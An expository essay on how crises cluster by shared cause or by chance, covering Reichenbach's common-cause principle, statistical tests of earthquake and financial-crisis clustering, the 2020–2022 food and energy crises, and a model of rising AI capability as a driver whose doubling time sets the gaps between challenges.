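# Crises with one cause and crises that coincide by chance: correlation, timing and the case for slowing the driver

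## What crisis clusters are and how they arise

A crisis cluster is a group of crises that happen close enough together to compete for the same ministers, hospitals, public money and attention. Some clusters arise by chance. For example, an earthquake and an unrelated bank failure can strike a country in the same month. Other clusters have a shared cause, as when one drought empties the reservoirs behind a country's hydroelectric dams and ruins its harvest.

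Crises that share a cause are harder to handle because they tend to arrive together, so people have to start on one before they have finished with another. But a shared cause also offers a single place to act, since weakening it weakens every crisis that depends on it. The argument for slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) draws on both points. How much each point matters in a particular case depends on how the crises are connected.

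### Crises, challenges, drivers and triggers

Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2023) define a crisis in *Global Polycrisis* as a sudden event or series of events that significantly harms a large number of people in a fairly short time. It calls for an urgent response, because delay makes the harm worse. Under this definition the harm has to happen, so the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 does not qualify, as they point out in a footnote. It created an acute risk of nuclear war, which would have been a crisis, but the war never happened.

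Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Polycrisis*, think this definition dates the start of a crisis too late. They define a crisis as a period of high and usually rising risk in which people must take critical decisions, so the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 counts. Both concepts are useful, and it is easier to give each its own word. From here on, a *crisis* involves actual harm, while a *challenge* is a development that forces a consequential decision and may become a crisis if people handle it badly or late. In these terms, the Soviet missiles in Cuba were a challenge that did not become a crisis.

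A *driver* is a continuing process whose level or speed affects when crises arrive or how bad they are. A *trigger* is a short, sharp event that sets a crisis off. Mark and colleagues use the example of a bridge whose supports corrode for years until an extreme gust of wind, the trigger, threatens to bring it down. The bridge might have survived either the corrosion or the gust alone. Engineers can't stop the gust, but they have years to treat the corrosion.

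### Four ways for crises to coincide

Suppose a country suffers a power shortage and a food shortage in the same year. They may coincide by chance, as when a fire destroys a power station while a plant disease spreads through the wheat. This is a *coincidental cluster*, whose members have independent causes. If the drought in the opening example contributed to both shortages, they form a *common-cause cluster*, in which a single driver makes every member more likely, earlier or worse. The power shortage may also cause the food shortage by shutting the factories that make fertiliser. This is a *cascade*, in which one crisis causes the next. There may also be *feedback*, in which each shortage worsens the other. The poor harvest forces the country to spend its foreign currency on grain, leaving less for imported fuel. This deepens the power shortage and cuts fertiliser output again.

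All four look alike from the outside, since in each the lights go out and bread runs short. They differ in what would happen if somebody intervened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces the long history of the idea that a cause is something that can be manipulated to change its effect. The standard illustration is a barometer. Its reading falls before a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, because falling air pressure causes both the lower reading and the storm.

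However, the intervention has to be clean. If an experimenter watches the air pressure and sets the needle to match it, the needle and the storm will still move together, and the experimenter won't learn whether one causes the other. A clean intervention on one event can affect the other only through the first. Importing electricity is a clean way to prevent the power shortage, but ending the drought is not, because rain would also save the harvest.

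| How the shortages coincide | Imported electricity prevents the power shortage: what happens to food? | The driver weakens: what happens to both? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing changes | They share no driver, so each needs its own remedy |
| Common cause | Nothing changes | Both become less likely or less severe |
| Cascade | The food shortage shrinks or never comes | Weakening whatever lies behind the power shortage reduces both |
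| Feedback | The food shortage shrinks, and preventing it would also have eased the power shortage | Both shrink, and the loop enlarges the saving |

Telling the structures apart requires both questions. Preventing the power shortage leaves the food shortage unchanged whether the two coincide by chance or share a cause. Weakening a shared driver reduces both shortages, but so does acting upstream of a cascade.

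Feedback between crises raises the value of acting almost anywhere. Suppose outside causes inflict one unit of harm through a power shortage and one through a food shortage, and each shortage adds half of its own size to the other. Each then settles at two units, for a total of four. Halving the outside causes cuts the total to two. Preventing the power shortage entirely cuts it to one, because the food shortage also loses what the power shortage was adding to it. Without the feedback, the total would have started at two, and either measure would have cut it to one. Strong feedback is therefore a reason to fight individual crises hard, apart from any reason it gives for slowing a driver.

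Economists faced the same classification problem in the 1990s, when currency crises hit one developing country after another. Masson (1999), in *Multiple Equilibria, Contagion and the Emerging Market Crises*, sorted the explanations into three groups. "Monsoonal effects" come from a common cause, such as a change in US monetary policy. "Spillovers" run from country to country, mainly through trade. "Pure contagion" is the spread of a crisis to a country whose economic fundamentals have not changed. Masson argued that common causes and trade links could not fully account for the crises that followed Mexico's in 1994 and Thailand's in 1997, and that shifts in investors' expectations must explain the rest.

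One version of contagion that Masson discusses, the "wake-up call" hypothesis, complicates the table. It holds that trouble in Thailand's banks led investors to look harder at Indonesia, Korea and Malaysia, and they disliked what they found. If that is right, rescuing Thailand might only have delayed its neighbours' crises, because the weakness was already there for some later event to expose. Masson doubted that the hypothesis explained much in general, because investors who had supposedly woken up to Latin America's problems were putting record sums into the region by 1996. Still, in any cascade, preventing the first crisis may either prevent the next one or only delay it.

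### The common-cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard account of how a shared cause shows up in probabilities, in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, three years after his death. Suppose two events A and B happen together more often than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

If neither causes the other, Reichenbach held, then some earlier event C causes both. Moreover, once C is held fixed the correlation disappears:

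P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given C) × P(B, given C)

The same equation holds when C is absent. In Reichenbach's terms, C *screens off* A from B. Someone who already knows whether C happened learns nothing more about B from hearing about A.

His own illustration was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers for this example. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if the food is tainted and 0.1 if it is not, so each is ill on 17% of nights (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17). They are both ill on 7.3% (0.64 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9), about two and a half times as often. But among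 tainted nights only, or untainted nights only, the two illnesses are independent.

The average number of illnesses per night is 0.34 with or without the correlation, but the restaurant changes how they bunch. The troupe has more nights when it loses both its leads and more nights when it loses neither.

The same numbers show the difference between observing and intervening. On nights when the leading lady happens to be well, the leading man's risk is only about 12%, because her health is a sign that the food was good. If the manager keeps her well with a private cook and a doctor, the leading man's risk stays at 17%, because her health is no longer a sign of whether the restaurant's food was good.

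The troupe's figures also show when it is better to act on the shared cause. Safe food would cut each actor's risk from 17% to 10%, preventing 0.07 illnesses per actor each night. Protecting one actor completely would prevent 0.17. With two actors, protecting one of them completely therefore prevents more illness than cleaning up the restaurant. With three or more who share the same risks, cleaning up the restaurant prevents more, and with ten it prevents about four times as many illnesses. The case for acting on a driver gets stronger as more crises depend on it and as it accounts for more of each crisis's risk. The cost of acting also matters, but these figures don't include it.

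Real drivers are seldom simply present or absent, as tainted food is. Droughts, for example, vary in severity. The same principle applies, so among years with exactly the same rainfall, power shortages and bad harvests should be independent. The two will still be correlated across all dry years grouped together, because the driest years will have more of both. Similarly, when two crises share two causes, holding one cause fixed leaves the correlation that the other produces.

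Reichenbach's principle also has two limits that matter for crises. First, it concerns patterns over many cases and can't show whether a particular case had a shared cause. Even in this troupe, where a shared cause certainly exists, the probability of tainted food on a night when both actors are ill is about 88%, so roughly one double illness in eight is a coincidence. Second, some correlations have no shared cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober observed that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with a high value of one tend to have a high value of the other, though nobody thinks the two are connected.

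The usual defence is that successive readings of a rising trend are not independent draws from a stable distribution, so bread prices and sea levels are not correlated in the sense the common cause principle requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but notes that the same reasoning applies to the theatre troupe, because an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. It certainly applies to crises, and statistical tests for clustering have to account for this dependence over time.

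### Stresses, triggers and the links between systems

Reichenbach considered pairs of events. Lawrence and colleagues study whole global systems, such as food, energy, finance and health, and describe how crises in these systems come to happen at the same time. In their model, a crisis needs both stresses and a trigger. Stresses are slow pressures that build up and weaken a system's ability to right itself. A trigger is a fast event that then pushes the system out of balance. They picture the system as a ball resting in a basin. Stresses make the basin shallower, so a trigger of a given size knocks the ball out more easily. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the stresses included interdependent bank balance sheets and opaque securities built on overvalued housing. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

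Systems can become linked at several points in this model. A common stress weakens two or more systems at once. An ageing population, for instance, increases demand for health care, shrinks the workforce and raises public spending. A common trigger sets off crises in several systems, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed did in energy and food. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system causes or changes a crisis in another, while in a feedback the crises affect each other. A stress in one system can also produce a trigger in another, as when climate heating drives animals into new contact with people and a virus crosses over.

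Most of this matches the four structures above. Domino effects are cascades, and a common stress is a driver. A common trigger fits less well. It correlates crises just as tainted food correlates illnesses, but it is a single, usually unpredictable event that cannot be slowed once it has happened. Stresses develop slowly enough that people can often see them coming. A shared cause is therefore much more likely to offer one place to act if it is a driver than if it is a trigger.

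Lawrence and colleagues use the term global *polycrisis* only for crises in several global systems that are causally entangled and together leave humanity markedly worse off. They deliberately exclude crises that coincide by chance, and agree with critics that the word would be of little use if it covered any coincidence of crises. They reject the phrase "perfect storm" for today's troubles because it suggests a temporary run of bad luck. They accept that two polycrises could unfold at the same time in separate sets of systems, and that not every crisis is significantly connected to every other.

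A definition can reasonably exclude coincidence, but that leaves open how many actual clusters meet it. Mark and colleagues report the objection that people tend to see connections between weakly related events. Others accept the connections but question whether they have a single cause. Both arguments are easier to assess for a cluster whose parts analysts have examined one by one.

### Food, energy and inflation, 2020 to 2022

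Between 2020 and 2022 the world went through a pandemic, an energy crisis, a steep rise in food prices and the worst inflation in decades. Máximo Torero Cullen of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) called the food price surge a "perfect storm" of pandemic stimulus, war and climate shocks, according to Global Issues' *'Perfect storm' of global crises drove years of food price surges* (2025). The phrase suggests that these causes coincided by chance, and some of them did.

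The energy crisis began before the war. By the autumn of 2021, natural gas in Europe and Asia cost around ten times as much as a year earlier. *What is behind soaring energy prices and what happens next?* (2021), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists several causes rather than a single shock: a long, cold northern winter, droughts that cut hydropower in Brazil, weak winds in Europe, and a series of breakdowns at plants that liquefy gas for shipping. Outages affected 27% more of the world's liquefied gas supply than the average for 2015 to 2020, and most were unplanned. Much of this looks like independent misfortune, as does La Niña, the Pacific weather pattern that brought drought to parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas, which *The changing drivers of inflation* lists among the causes of high food prices.

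Other ingredients trace back to the pandemic. Demand for fuel rebounded exceptionally fast once economies reopened, just as producers were catching up on maintenance that lockdowns had delayed. Governments' relief spending raised demand for nearly everything. The pandemic was therefore a common cause of higher energy and food prices. It was also a crisis itself, so anyone who counts it as part of the cluster will describe the same links as a cascade.

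In 2021 the IEA noted that the Russian company Gazprom was honouring its long-term contracts but had cut short-term sales and left its European storage sites low on gas. At the time this looked like one more coincidence. The IEA's later *Global Energy Crisis* describes Russia as having begun to withhold gas from Europe months before the invasion. If Russia did so to prepare for the war, which is an inference and not an IEA finding, then part of the apparent bad luck of 2021 shared a cause with the shock of 2022.

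Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a common trigger, since both countries were major food exporters and Russia was the largest exporter of fossil fuels. But the systems it hit were already under strain, and food would have been expensive even without the war. The UN Global Crisis Response Group's *Global impact of the war in Ukraine* (2022) records that the FAO's food price index had reached a record high that February, before the war started. The index set another record in March.

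There was also a cascade from gas prices to food prices. Gas is the main raw material for nitrogen fertiliser, and European producers were already cutting output in 2021 because gas was too expensive. The UN group warned in June 2022 that high fertiliser prices would shrink harvests the following year and that new fertiliser plants take at least two years to start up. Prevention fairly clearly needed to start with gas, because cheaper gas in 2021 would have eased food prices later, while a bumper wheat crop would have done little to lower the price of gas.

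The UN group also saw feedback loops starting to form. Higher food and energy prices raised inflation, which pushed up interest rates. Higher rates weakened the currencies of developing countries, which then paid even more for imported food and fuel. Governments added another loop by restricting exports to protect their citizens, and these restrictions eventually covered almost a fifth of the calories traded worldwide.

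It is less certain how far these loops ran. Blanchard and Bernanke's *An Analysis of Pandemic-Era Inflation in 11 Economies* traces the inflation mainly to supply disruptions and jumps in food and energy prices. It finds that the effects did not persist as they had in the 1970s, partly because central banks had credible inflation targets. But the study covers eleven economies, and the UN group feared for poor importers with heavy debts. The result therefore shows that institutions can break such a loop, but not that every country had institutions able to do so.

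Whatever their causes, the crises drew on the same resources. The IEA points out that governments that had borrowed heavily to get through the pandemic were less able to shield households from energy bills. About 1.2 billion people lived in countries that the UN group judged to be severely exposed on food, energy and finance at once and unable to cope.

All four structures were present in this cluster, so the categories describe the links between crises better than they describe whole clusters. No single action on the causes would have prevented the cluster. The war and the droughts would still have happened with a milder pandemic, and peace in Ukraine would not have prevented the rebound. Acting on energy would probably have helped most, since food prices and inflation both depended on it. But energy was itself one of the crises, and no single driver caused them all.

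### Rising AI capability as a driver

Rising AI capability is a more promising candidate for a driver in the full sense. It is a continuing process with both a level, what the best systems can do, and a speed, how fast that level rises. People can influence it because it depends on research, computer chips and money. A range of challenges may depend on it, from AI-assisted weapons and mass job loss to the loss of human control over AI systems. If such challenges arrive as capability passes certain levels, its speed determines how closely they follow one another. The extreme case is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress becomes very fast. Challenges that might have come years apart could then arrive within months. Lawrence and colleagues give AI a more modest role, in which it transforms the global information system while other systems undergo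 upheavals of their own. The argument for slowing AI needs the stronger premise that capability helps cause many of the coming challenges and supplies a large share of the risk in each.

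## Telling a shared cause from a coincidence

The argument for slowing a driver fails if the crises don't share one. A run of crises is weak evidence of a shared driver, because independent events cluster more than most people expect.

### How independent crises bunch

The standard model of unrelated events is the *Poisson process*. Events occur at a constant average rate, and none of them affects when the next one comes. If a period contains α events on average, the probability that it contains exactly n is

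P(n) = αⁿ e^(−α) / n!

The gaps between events are very uneven. If the average gap is m, then according to the formula used by Ben-Naim, Daub and Johnson (2013), in *Recurrence Statistics of Great Earthquakes*, the probability that a gap lasts longer than t is

P(gap > t) = e^(−t/m)

If crises occur independently and average one a year, 39% of the gaps between them are shorter than six months and 14% are longer than two years. Short gaps are common because a new crisis is just as likely on the day after the last one as on any other day.

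If ten independent crises fall at random over ten years, on average between three and four of those years have no crisis. An even spread of one crisis a year happens about once in 2,800 such decades.

A simple test for clustering compares the variance of the yearly counts with their mean, which are equal in a Poisson process. Daub, Ben-Naim and colleagues (2012), in *Are megaquakes clustered?*, treat a ratio well above 1, called *overdispersion*, as a sign of clustering. Suppose two of the ten years had three crises each, one had two, two had one and the other five had none. The mean is 1 and the variance is 1.4. A ratio of 1.4 is weak evidence of clustering, because ten crises scattered at random over ten years give a ratio at least that high about 16% of the time. If instead one year had four crises, another had three and three years had one each, the ratio would be 1.8. Random scattering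 would produce a ratio at least that high about 4% of the time.

Both drivers and cascades can raise the ratio. A driver that produces an average of two crises a year in half the years, and none in the rest, gives a ratio of 2. So does a cascade in which every crisis sets off exactly one more in the same year, because this doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. A high ratio is therefore evidence against independence at a constant rate, but it doesn't show which kind of dependence produced it.

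### The great earthquakes of 2004 to 2011

Seismologists had to apply this reasoning to a cluster of great earthquakes. One of magnitude 9.0 struck off Sumatra in December 2004, followed by one of 8.8 in Chile in 2010 and one of 9.0 in Japan in 2011. According to *The Recent Rate of Great Earthquakes*, a 2011 conference abstract, there were five earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 or more from 2004 to 2011, compared with eleven between 1900 and 2004. Some researchers suspected that the whole planet had entered an active period. Bufe and Perkins (2005) had already argued, in *Evidence for a global seismic-moment release sequence*, that great earthquakes clustered between 1952 and 1964. They put the probability of such a cluster arising by chance at 4% for earthquakes of about magnitude 9 and 0.2% for those of 8.6 and above.

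Earthquakes cause aftershocks nearby, but researchers disputed whether great earthquakes on opposite sides of the world are connected. In *Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes*, Michael (2011) ran three classes of test on earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more since 1900 and found that independent events at a constant rate, plus local aftershocks, were enough to account for the record. One test compared the rate of earthquakes in the months and years after each great earthquake with the rate at other times. The rate rose significantly only in some of the shorter periods, and the rise disappeared once aftershocks were removed from the data.

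Shearer and Stark (2012), in *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased*, came to the same conclusion. They removed every earthquake that followed a larger one within three years and 1,000 kilometres, which left 75 of magnitude 8 or more between 1900 and August 2011. Nine of these fell in the roughly six years from December 2004 to March 2011, compared with an average of about four for a period of that length. The chance of at least nine would have been less than 3% if someone had picked those six years in advance, but a busy period can fall anywhere in a century. Shearer and Stark simulated 100,000 random catalogues with the same number of earthquakes, and about 85% contained a period at least as busy.

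They also applied three general tests for departures from a Poisson process, one of which used the variance of the counts across 100 equal periods. Depending on the test and the minimum magnitude, between 7.5% and 94% of random catalogues looked at least as irregular as the real catalogue with its aftershocks removed. Researchers usually reject chance only when this percentage is below 5%.

Some features of the earthquake record look improbable. The longest quiet spell, almost 40 years without an earthquake of magnitude 8.5 or more, had a probability of about 1.3%. Ben-Naim and colleagues found that only about one random sequence in 300 had gaps as variable as those between earthquakes of at least that size. They judged this not rare enough to conclude with confidence that great earthquakes cluster. They also noted Shearer and Stark's point that such a probability may be too low when researchers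 choose the magnitude threshold after seeing the data.

Shearer and Stark generated 1,000 random earthquake catalogues and searched each one for its most surprising cluster, varying the minimum magnitude and the number of earthquakes. In 74% of the catalogues they found a cluster that should occur less than 5% of the time, and in 30% they found one that should occur less than 1% of the time. People who notice a run of crises and then calculate how unlikely it was are making the same kind of search, usually without counting the other runs that would have seemed just as striking.

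### How real clusters escape detection

A test that fails to reject chance does not show that chance was responsible. With aftershocks left in, Shearer and Stark's two tests for clustering easily rejected chance for the 1,756 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. They did not reject it for the 82 of magnitude 8 or more, even though that catalogue also contained aftershocks. Daub and colleagues had the same problem, and reasoned that if their tests could miss known clustering, they might also miss clustering that nobody knows about.

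Dimer de Oliveira (2012), in *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*, used simulated earthquakes to measure how often statistical tests detect real clustering. The simulation had about three active periods per century, each lasting 15 years, with about four earthquakes per decade during those periods and none outside them. He generated thousands of 110-year records and tested each one. A test on the gaps between earthquakes detected the clustering in about 40% of the records, and a test on the number of earthquakes per period detected it in only about 20%. The best test reached about 80%, but it required the long-run average rate, which can't be reliably estimated from a single century.

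These figures show how far a test result should move someone's opinion. Suppose a person thinks chance and clustering of this strength are equally likely, and uses the test on gaps with the usual 5% threshold. If the test does not reject chance, their probability for chance should rise only from 50% to about 61%. If the test rejects chance, their probability for clustering should rise from 50% to about 89%. Global crises are at least as scarce as great earthquakes, so a failure to reject chance for them would be similarly uninformative.

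Changes in measurement can also create clusters. Daub and colleagues found more clustering than chance would produce among earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above, even after they removed aftershocks. The first half of the record contained about 20% more of these earthquakes than the second, and each half looked random on its own. Seismologists may have overestimated magnitudes in the early twentieth century, when instruments were sparse. Records of human crises have a similar weakness, though they tend to be more complete for later years.

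### Shocks in 175 countries

*Dynamics of the polycrisis* (Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest count of coinciding crises, combining existing databases that cover 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. It counts *shocks*, meaning sudden events with noticeable impacts, in six categories: climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict. The shocks include floods, earthquakes, disease outbreaks, currency crises, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks. Many are too small to be crises in the sense used here. The main disaster database, for instance, includes any event that killed at least ten people or affected at least a hundred.

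For each country and year, Delannoy and colleagues listed the types of shock that occurred and counted every pair. A country with a flood, a currency crisis and a terrorist attack in the same year contributed three pairs. They then divided the total by the maximum possible, which is the number of pairs there would be if every country suffered every type of shock every year.

The co-occurrence of shocks rose in every region between 1970 and 2000. It rose fastest in Asia, where it reached almost 1.75% of the maximum, while the other regions peaked between 0.5% and 1%. After 2000 it declined in every region except the Middle East and Africa, where it levelled off. At least up to 2019, these trends contradict the common belief that shocks coincide more and more often.

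The most frequent combinations of shock categories were climatic with technological, climatic with conflict, conflict with technological, and two technological shocks of different types. Among individual types, the top three pairs were terrorist attacks with civil conflicts, floods and currency crises, partly because the databases contain far more terrorist attacks than any other shock. With terrorism excluded, the top pairs were floods with currency crises, civil conflicts with currency crises, and floods with storms.

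Delannoy and colleagues caution that these figures don't show that the shocks were connected. The number of pairs rises with the number of shocks, even if every shock is independent. Two unrelated types of shock that each strike in 20% of years will coincide in 4% of years. If both become twice as common, they will coincide in 16%. Recorded technological shocks rose from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 300 in the early 2000s and then fell to around 200, so some of the rise and fall in co-occurrence would be expected even if the shocks were unconnected. To find a connection, researchers would have to compare the number of pairs with the number expected if the shocks were independent, as in Reichenbach's inequality. Reporting also improved over the period, and Delannoy and colleagues think more systematic recording helps explain the change after 2000.

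Even if floods and currency crises coincided more often than they would if they were independent, there could be more than one explanation. Floods may weaken the currency by ruining export crops, which would be a cascade. A Pacific weather pattern may bring floods to one part of a country and drought to its main exporting region, which would be a common cause. Or the extra coincidences may come from pooling data from different countries, some of which have more of both problems every year.

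Knowing which shock came first would be of limited help, because a common cause can affect one thing sooner than another, as when falling air pressure moves a barometer before it brings a storm. Yearly counts also miss slow cascades, such as the effect of gas prices on fertiliser and then on the following year's harvest. Delannoy and colleagues left these slow processes for future work. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure the suspected driver and check whether the shocks become independent when it is held fixed.

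### Common shocks and contagion in financial markets

Economists who study financial crises have far more data, because stock markets produce new prices every day. Researchers looking for contagion beyond Masson's "monsoonal effects" (common causes) and "spillovers" (cascades) usually checked whether two markets became more strongly correlated after a crash, and took a significant rise as a sign that the crisis had changed how the markets were linked.

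Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, showed that this method finds contagion too easily. Suppose Belgian share prices always move by a fixed fraction of any movement in Hong Kong, plus some local noise. In calm months Hong Kong barely moves, so the local noise dominates and the correlation is low. During a crash Hong Kong moves a great deal while the local noise stays the same. More of the movement in Belgium now comes from Hong Kong, and the correlation rises even though the link between the markets hasn't changed. If ρ is the correlation in calm times and the variance of the first market rises by a proportion δ, the measured correlation becomes

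ρ* = ρ √[(1 + δ) / (1 + δρ²)]

*Contagion, spillover and interdependence* (Rigobon, 2016) reports that variances commonly rise tenfold in such episodes. δ is then 9, so a correlation of 0.2 in calm times would measure 0.54 in the crisis.

The correction greatly changes the results for the Hong Kong crash of October 1997. Forbes and Rigobon compared Hong Kong's correlations with 27 other markets in the month after the crash with those over the whole period since the start of 1996. Before the correction, 15 of the 27 markets showed a significant rise in correlation, but after it only Italy did. Belgium's correlation with Hong Kong rose from 0.14 before the crash to 0.71 during it, or from 0.15 to 0.37 when corrected. Forbes and Rigobon found similar results for the Mexican crisis of 1994 and the American crash of 1987.

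However, one month is a short sample. The standard error of Belgium's corrected figure for the crash was about 0.25, so the test could easily have missed a moderate strengthening of the link. The correction also assumes that no unobserved shock hit both markets at once and that influence ran in only one direction. Forbes and Rigobon used interest rates to control for common shocks, but acknowledged that this measure was imperfect.

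The result therefore concerns whether links between markets grew stronger, and is little help in identifying what those links were. Two markets can be steadily interdependent because they trade with each other or because the same foreign interest rates affect both. For crises in general, a higher correlation in bad times may only mean that the shocks were bigger, so it is not enough to show that the world's systems have become more closely linked.

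One way to trace the direction of influence is to find news that directly affects only one country and see whether other markets move. This comes close to the clean intervention that identifies a cause, but suitable news is rare, and Forbes and Rigobon knew of only two studies that had tried to use it. Rigobon prefers to measure spillovers using changes in volatility, which cause problems for other methods. If the links between markets stay constant, comparing calm and turbulent periods can help show how strongly each market affects the other. Rigobon still concludes that no single technique solves the whole problem.

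Masson points out that rival explanations sometimes predict the same observations. For example, when a government changes its monetary policy after a devaluation, investors may have attacked the currency because they expected the change, or their attack may have forced the government to make it. Masson suggests that economists may then have to choose the more plausible explanation.

### Evidence for a driver when events are few

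Plausibility is easier to judge when the mechanism is known, because it should have effects beyond the few large events that prompted the question. Shearer and Stark made this an important part of their case against global clustering. If great earthquakes set off distant ones the way they set off aftershocks, smaller earthquakes should also have become more frequent. Their rate stayed close to its historical average, although a change would have been easier to see because they are much more numerous. The largest earthquakes of the 1950s and 1960s also came near the end of the active period, whereas an aftershock sequence starts with its largest earthquake.

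Local swarms of earthquakes often have a driver, such as fluid moving through rock. But according to Shearer and Stark, nobody had proposed a plausible global driver that would have escaped other observations. A driver of human crises should likewise leave traces in near misses and minor incidents, which are more common than crises and so give researchers more cases to test.

A *dose-response relation*, in which more of the driver brings more crises, or earlier or worse ones, is further evidence of a shared cause. Heavier smokers developed lung cancer more often, which helped establish that smoking causes it. But this evidence requires a driver that has varied, because if it has only ever risen, anything else that rose over the same years will fit the crises about as well. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, for example, are correlated simply because both rose over the same period.

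Comparing places or sectors can help, provided no other important factor varies along with the suspected cause. AI capability, for example, differs across domains. If it drives a set of harms, they should tend to appear first where systems are most capable, after allowing for how widely people use those systems.

Predicting future crises avoids choosing a pattern after seeing the data, but the prediction has to be one that is unlikely to come true by chance. After the Japanese earthquake, Bufe told Live Science, for its article *Are We in an Age of Great Earthquakes?*, that another magnitude 9 had a better than even chance of occurring within the next decade or so. None came in the following ten years. But there had been five since 1900, and at that rate, without any clustering, the chance of at least one in any decade is about 36%. The failure therefore counts only slightly against Bufe's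 theory.

Shearer and Stark noted that if three more earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 or above had struck around the world in the year after their catalogue ended, two of their three tests would have rejected chance. The equivalent for AI would be to predict when a challenge that hasn't yet arrived will do so, and at what level of capability. The level matters because a challenge that arrived on time but at a very different level would be evidence that something other than capability was driving it.

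## Whether a shared cause makes crises arrive together

Crises that share a cause can still arrive one after another, just as a late train is late at every station on its line but reaches them in turn. This is easy to miss because "correlated" has two meanings. It can mean that possible futures with more of one crisis tend to have more of the others, or that the crises happen close together in time in the future that actually occurs.

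A shared cause produces correlation across futures. Whether it also brings crises close together in time depends on how the driver changes and on how each crisis responds to it. Crises can also arrive together by chance, without any correlation across futures.

### Correlation across possible futures

Suppose a country faces n possible crises, each with probability p in a given year. It should expect np crises a year however strongly they are correlated. Correlation affects how far the actual number strays from that average. A single yes-or-no event has a variance of p(1 − p), so n independent ones have a variance of np(1 − p). Correlation adds rp(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of crises, where r is the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always strike in the same years. The total is

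Variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori give an equivalent formula in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* and describe where the need for it arose. In toxicology, for example, researchers counted the affected fetuses in each litter and found that simple models without correlation fitted the counts poorly.

A correlation too weak to notice between two crises can matter a great deal among many, because r is multiplied by n − 1. If r is 0.01, the correlation raises the variance by 1% for two possible crises and roughly doubles it for a hundred.

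Suppose ten possible crises each have an average 10% chance of striking in any year. They could be independent, or they could share a driver that is high in a fifth of years and low in the rest. With the shared driver, each crisis has a 40% chance in high years and a 2.5% chance in low years, so the average is still 10%.

| | Independent | Shared driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of crises a year | 1 | 1 |
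| Correlation between any two crises (r) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the yearly number | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Years with no crisis | 35% | 62% |
| Years with four or more crises | 1.3% | 12.4% |

The shared driver makes quiet years nearly twice as common and very bad years almost ten times as common. Weakening it would reduce both the average number of crises and their bunching.

The correlation of 0.25 comes from year-to-year variation in the crises' shared probability. That probability is 30 percentage points above its average in a fifth of years and 7.5 points below it in the rest, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.075², or 0.0225. Dividing by p(1 − p), which is 0.09, gives 0.25. Credit analysts use the same structure, a *Bernoulli mixture model*, for borrowers who may default together. In *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024), defaults are independent of one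 another once the common risk factor is known, which Reichenbach called screening off, and each default becomes more likely as the factor rises.

In the ten-crisis example the driver changes from year to year, so crises that are correlated across futures also bunch together over time. Suppose instead that the driver settles permanently at its high or low level, and nobody knows in advance which. The correlation across futures is the same. But if the level is high, crises average about four a year, with a variance of 2.4. The ratio of variance to mean is then 0.6, so by the usual test for clustering the crises look more regular than chance. Someone who had only that one history would find no sign of the correlation.

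### When a growing driver reaches each threshold

AI capability doesn't switch between high and low years. It has been growing roughly exponentially on some measures, and different challenges may arrive at different levels. A simple model of this starts with a driver at level A that doubles every d months. After t months its level is A × 2^(t/d). If challenge i arrives when the driver reaches a threshold L_i, its arrival time is

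t_i = d × log₂(L_i / A)

Subtracting this from the arrival time of a later challenge j gives the arrival gap between them:

Gap = d × log₂(L_j / L_i)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two thresholds, so the gap is that number multiplied by the doubling time. The starting level A cancels out.

One measure of AI capability, the *time horizon*, gives realistic values for d. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the longest time horizon doubled about every 196 days, or 6.4 months, between 2019 and 2025. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The table adds a doubling time of one month to represent an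 intelligence explosion.

| Second threshold compared with the first | Gap if d is 6.4 months | Gap if d is 3.6 months | Gap if d is 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 16 times as high | 26 months | 14 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 times as high | 64 months | 36 months | 10 months |

Faster growth in the driver shortens all the gaps between challenges by the same proportion. But even at the recent pace, challenges can arrive years apart if their thresholds are far enough apart. Two challenges whose thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand would arrive three years apart, although both depend entirely on the same driver.

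The distance between the thresholds is much less certain than the driver's growth rate. In a 2023 analysis published by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, Tom Davidson estimated the distance between AI that can readily perform a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and artificial general intelligence. He measured it in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from about 10 to about 100 million was plausible. If effective compute doubled every six months, a rate chosen only for illustration, covering that distance would take between 20 months and 13 years.

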